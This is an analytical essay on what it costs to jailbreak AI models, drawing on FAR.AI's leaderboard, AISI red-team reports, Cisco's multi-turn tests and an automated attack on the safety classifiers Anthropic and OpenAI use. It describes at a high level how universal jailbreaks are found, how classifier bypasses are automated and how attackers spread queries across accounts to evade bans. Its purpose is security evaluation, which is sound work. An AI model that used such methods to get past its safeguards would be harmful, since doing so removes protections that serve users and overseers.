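| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

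FAR.AI's headline result is that Grok and Gemini were each jailbroken for under $300. That figure is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Random search found 63 for Grok at an average of $58 each and 18 for Gemini at $278 each, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. The estimates in the table are mostly higher because they correct for near-duplicates and include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.

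FAR.AI's technical results don't support the claim in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 is enough to develop an attack on Grok that works in every domain tested. Most jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain, and the team found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models.

An experienced attacker would need far fewer tries than random search. Of the red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 were universal in at least one domain against Grok, or one in every 1.3, compared with one in 16 for random search. Against Gemini, 231 were universal in at least one domain, or one in every 2.2, compared with one in 56. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the candidates to either model. None worked against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

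The automated judge may make the biology results look better than they should. When Timm and colleagues checked it against 600 human verdicts, it wrongly reported a success in only 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology it missed a third. At that rate, it would count only 48 successes for a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests, fewer than the 54 needed to qualify as universal. The judge probably misses fewer of the most complete answers, since an earlier version of Grok did have universal biology jailbreaks by the same standard. Even so, the biology column is weaker evidence of safety than the others.

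This problem matters less for the two models that withstood the attacks. Human reviewers found no real successes in a random sample of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models from the same companies, so there were none for the judge to miss.

### What $14,200 means

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 for each model that withstood its attacks is a statistical minimum calculated from the number of candidates that failed, not the amount it spent. After 1,000 failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3%, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need more than 333 candidates on average. Testing 333 candidates would cost $14,200, though a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

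The exact figure of $14,200 is doubtful. It is the same in all twelve cells of the table without a universal jailbreak, although the models presumably differ in price per attempt. It also stays the same if the attacker skips the screening test. When almost no candidate passes that test, the formula implies that skipping it makes the search about 13 times more expensive, because each candidate then takes 103 attempts instead of 8. The formula therefore can't give $14,200 both with and without screening. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who skips the test, the minimum for one who uses it would be closer to $1,100.

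A more serious limitation is that the tests exclude attacks that adjust to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. The minimum is therefore least informative for those models. They also note that their prices assume the attacker already has their software, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a newcomer would pay.

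Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested 15 models to compare single-prompt attacks with attacks over several turns. The models were slightly older versions, and Cisco counted individual successes, not universal jailbreaks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with a single prompt and 11.16% over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. At those rates, an attacker using several turns would need about 9 attempts per success instead of 46 on the Claude model, and 4 instead of 36 on the GPT model, although each attempt would take more messages. Success rates rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 but fell for Amazon's three Nova models.

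FAR.AI's ranking seems more reliable than its prices. The order of the four models stayed the same when the team changed the settings in its formula. An August ranking by the security company F5 (2026) also put Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

The prices also don't account for harmless requests that a defense wrongly blocks. Fable 5's wide safety margin probably helped it withstand attacks, but the dollar formula would give the same result whether a classifier blocked one harmless request in a thousand or one in ten.

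### Fifteen minutes for an open model

In another FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every time they directly asked for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But three attacks that need no advanced expertise succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain.

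The easiest attack took about 15 minutes and worked on every request. Somebody had shared it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new one unchanged. The other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. At the illustrative $50 an hour used for other expert work, the three cost $12.50, $37.50 and $125. The first figure is probably too high, since copying a published prompt takes no special skill.

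The attacks also left the model nearly as capable as before in biology, chemistry and coding. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, measured large losses in capability when attackers disguised their requests to get past Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker who faces no classifier has less need for such disguises. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it to hinder attackers.

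These prices matter beyond DeepSeek because attackers can choose their target. Someone who needs the most capable model available might have to attack Fable 5, but anyone satisfied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro can pay $12.50 instead. Insulting or malevolent conversation doesn't require a frontier model, so someone who only wants to talk to such a character can choose whichever model is cheapest to attack. A stronger defense on one model can still hinder people who want that particular product to misbehave, for example to embarrass its maker, and protect ordinary users who never meant to bring out the character.

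### Hours of expert work at AISI

AISI's red team works with developers and attacks their models before or after release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

However, the time needed to break a model's safeguards had gone up. AISI compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert using a publicly known attack took 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

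The comparison covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended domains, so it doesn't establish an industry-wide trend. The price is also still too low to stop a serious attacker who could hire the right person. At $50 an hour, it rose from about $8 to $350, and at $200 an hour it would have risen from $33 to $1,400. Finding someone who can do this work in 7 hours may be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

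AISI's results are compatible with FAR.AI's finding that two models withstood its attacks in July 2026. AISI's experts could invent new attacks and adjust them as they went, while FAR.AI tested fixed combinations of known techniques. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also came out before either of those models, and AISI later made partial progress against Fable 5.

### Ten minutes outside the defended area

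Xander Davies gives the most relevant comparison for harmful characters in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work. His team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The table lists this difference with the others in expert time, with labor at $50 an hour.

| What differs | Less time | More time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
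| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | $8 and over $350 |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | $25 and $250 |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | $8 and $250 |

The first row comes from AISI and the others from Davies, who calls attack time a rough measure. He attributes the gap between kinds of harm to companies' investment in defenses against a narrow set of misuse requests. A model can therefore look very robust in its developer's report while people quickly post examples of its toxic output online.

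The best available estimate is that a skilled person needs ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak outside the defended area. The talk doesn't list which kinds of harm fall outside that area, and the estimate doesn't measure how long it takes to prompt a model into a harmful character. That may take even less time, because a universal jailbreak has to work on many requests, and making a model rude to one user is an easier goal, as the 2024 many-shot tests suggested.

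AISI suggests another reason for the gap: misuse is easier to block without making the product worse when few legitimate requests resemble it. Harmful characters are harder to block in this way because writers need them for so much fiction.

### Investment matters more than capability

Davies's team hasn't found that greater capability is the main cause of models becoming harder to jailbreak. Davies says people once expected models to improve this way because they thought a more intelligent model would detect what the attacker was doing.

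AISI ran a public competition with Gray Swan AI in which people attacked many models. AISI then compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with its resistance to attacks collected from the competition. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This effect was small compared with the fortyfold difference in expert time.

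One benchmark is a crude measure of capability, and the competition involved several kinds of attack, so the exact number is weak evidence. But the FAR.AI results fit the same explanation. All four companies on the leaderboard build highly capable models, yet the prices differ enormously. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest defenses to more than a year of work on several layers of protection. So a company that wants to make harmful characters expensive to elicit would probably have to work on that problem directly, because better models and weapons classifiers may not solve it.

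### Whether automation replaces the expert

Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that most of the published defenses they tested failed once attackers adapted to them. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

Running the attack cost about $330 for 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and about $210 for 800,000 queries to OpenAI's, a small fraction of a cent per query. On average, the answers from Anthropic's system contained 68% of the required technical detail, after some further prompting, and those from OpenAI's contained 75.6%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty program.

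But $330 is only the price of running the attack. AISI says that developing it took months, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Suppose that development takes 500 hours at $50 an hour, or $25,000. The average cost of m jailbreaks is then

average cost = $25,000/m + $330

The first jailbreak costs $25,330, more than the $20,000 prize that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak in its 2025 public challenge. The average falls to $2,830 if the attacker makes ten and to $580 for a hundred, because the attacker can reuse the same program against a new question, an updated classifier or another company's model.

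Automation replaces many hours of expert work with cheap computing, but only after someone has paid to develop the software. FAR.AI's prices leave out this initial cost, since they assume that the attacker already has its toolkit. The initial cost could fall to almost nothing if someone published a working program, which is why AISI withheld the code and some of the details. It could also fall if AI agents did more of the development work. A defense that is expensive to break mainly because experts are scarce may therefore lose that protection quickly.

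In the AISI test, the automated attack only got requests past the classifier, so the team needed a separate jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals. They used a basic one that a person had found, and AISI says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop. When a harmful character avoids the topics the classifiers cover, the model's own training is the only one of these two barriers that remains.

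### What account bans add

AISI ran its attack from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. A real attacker would trigger the classifier over and over, and on an ordinary account this would probably lead to a ban. The extra cost is roughly

cost of bans = (flagged queries / flags allowed per account) × price of a new account

AISI doesn't say how many of the 660,000 queries the classifier flagged, and companies don't publish the number of flags that leads to a ban. If half were flagged, the company allowed 100 flags per account, and each new account cost $5, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts costing $16,500, or 50 times the price of the queries. If the company allowed only 10 flags per account, the accounts would cost $165,000.

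A strict limit need not hurt many ordinary users. Anthropic's newest published classifier system refused about one query in 2,000, so someone who sends 50 queries a day would see a refusal about once every 40 days. The limit would mainly affect biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate work sets off the classifiers more often.

Attackers could respond by spreading their queries over many accounts so that no single account is flagged often. AISI therefore recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across all their traffic, not just within each exchange. This should work best against automated attacks that need hundreds of thousands of queries. It would help much less against the expert who took 7 hours, who may need only a few hundred queries, and hardly at all against someone who copies a prompt that already works.

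Bans are also a poor defense against harmful characters, because they depend on something noticing the attack, and weapons classifiers aren't looking for insults.

### What patching adds

A company that controls its model can also fix a jailbreak after discovering it, so an attacker who wants continued access has to keep paying to find new ones. If finding a jailbreak costs F dollars and it works for T days, access costs F/T dollars a day. At AISI's $330, a jailbreak that lasts 100 days costs $3.30 a day, and one that the company fixes after one day costs $330 a day. A quick fix may not deter an attacker who needs answers for only one afternoon.

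Laboratory tests usually end with the first success, so they leave out this cost. They also don't distinguish between fixing one prompt and fixing the weakness behind it. AISI warns that improving the classifiers alone may not stop its automated attack, because the program can search for a new jailbreak. Since AISI told them about the method, Anthropic and OpenAI have added defenses aimed at it, but AISI hasn't published what the attack costs now.

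Comparing successive versions of a model gives some evidence. The red-teamer's candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Timm and colleagues found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. A publicly shared attack on DeepSeek's old model still worked on the new one. Anyone can download the new model's weights, so DeepSeek can't fix the copies people already have.

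It is hard for outsiders to tell how quickly the more careful companies fix jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts reports through HackerOne and monitors use after the fact, and its draft severity scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak with no near-term fix. But on December 5, 2026, *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reported a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that nobody was answering emails about it. The researcher had described several such methods in July. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how serious the jailbreak is.

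The company also has to consider the behavior worth fixing before it will patch it. Anthropic's HackerOne program for Fable 5 covers cyber jailbreaks. A prompt that only makes the model cruel would fall outside it, so an attacker who found one might be able to use it for much longer.
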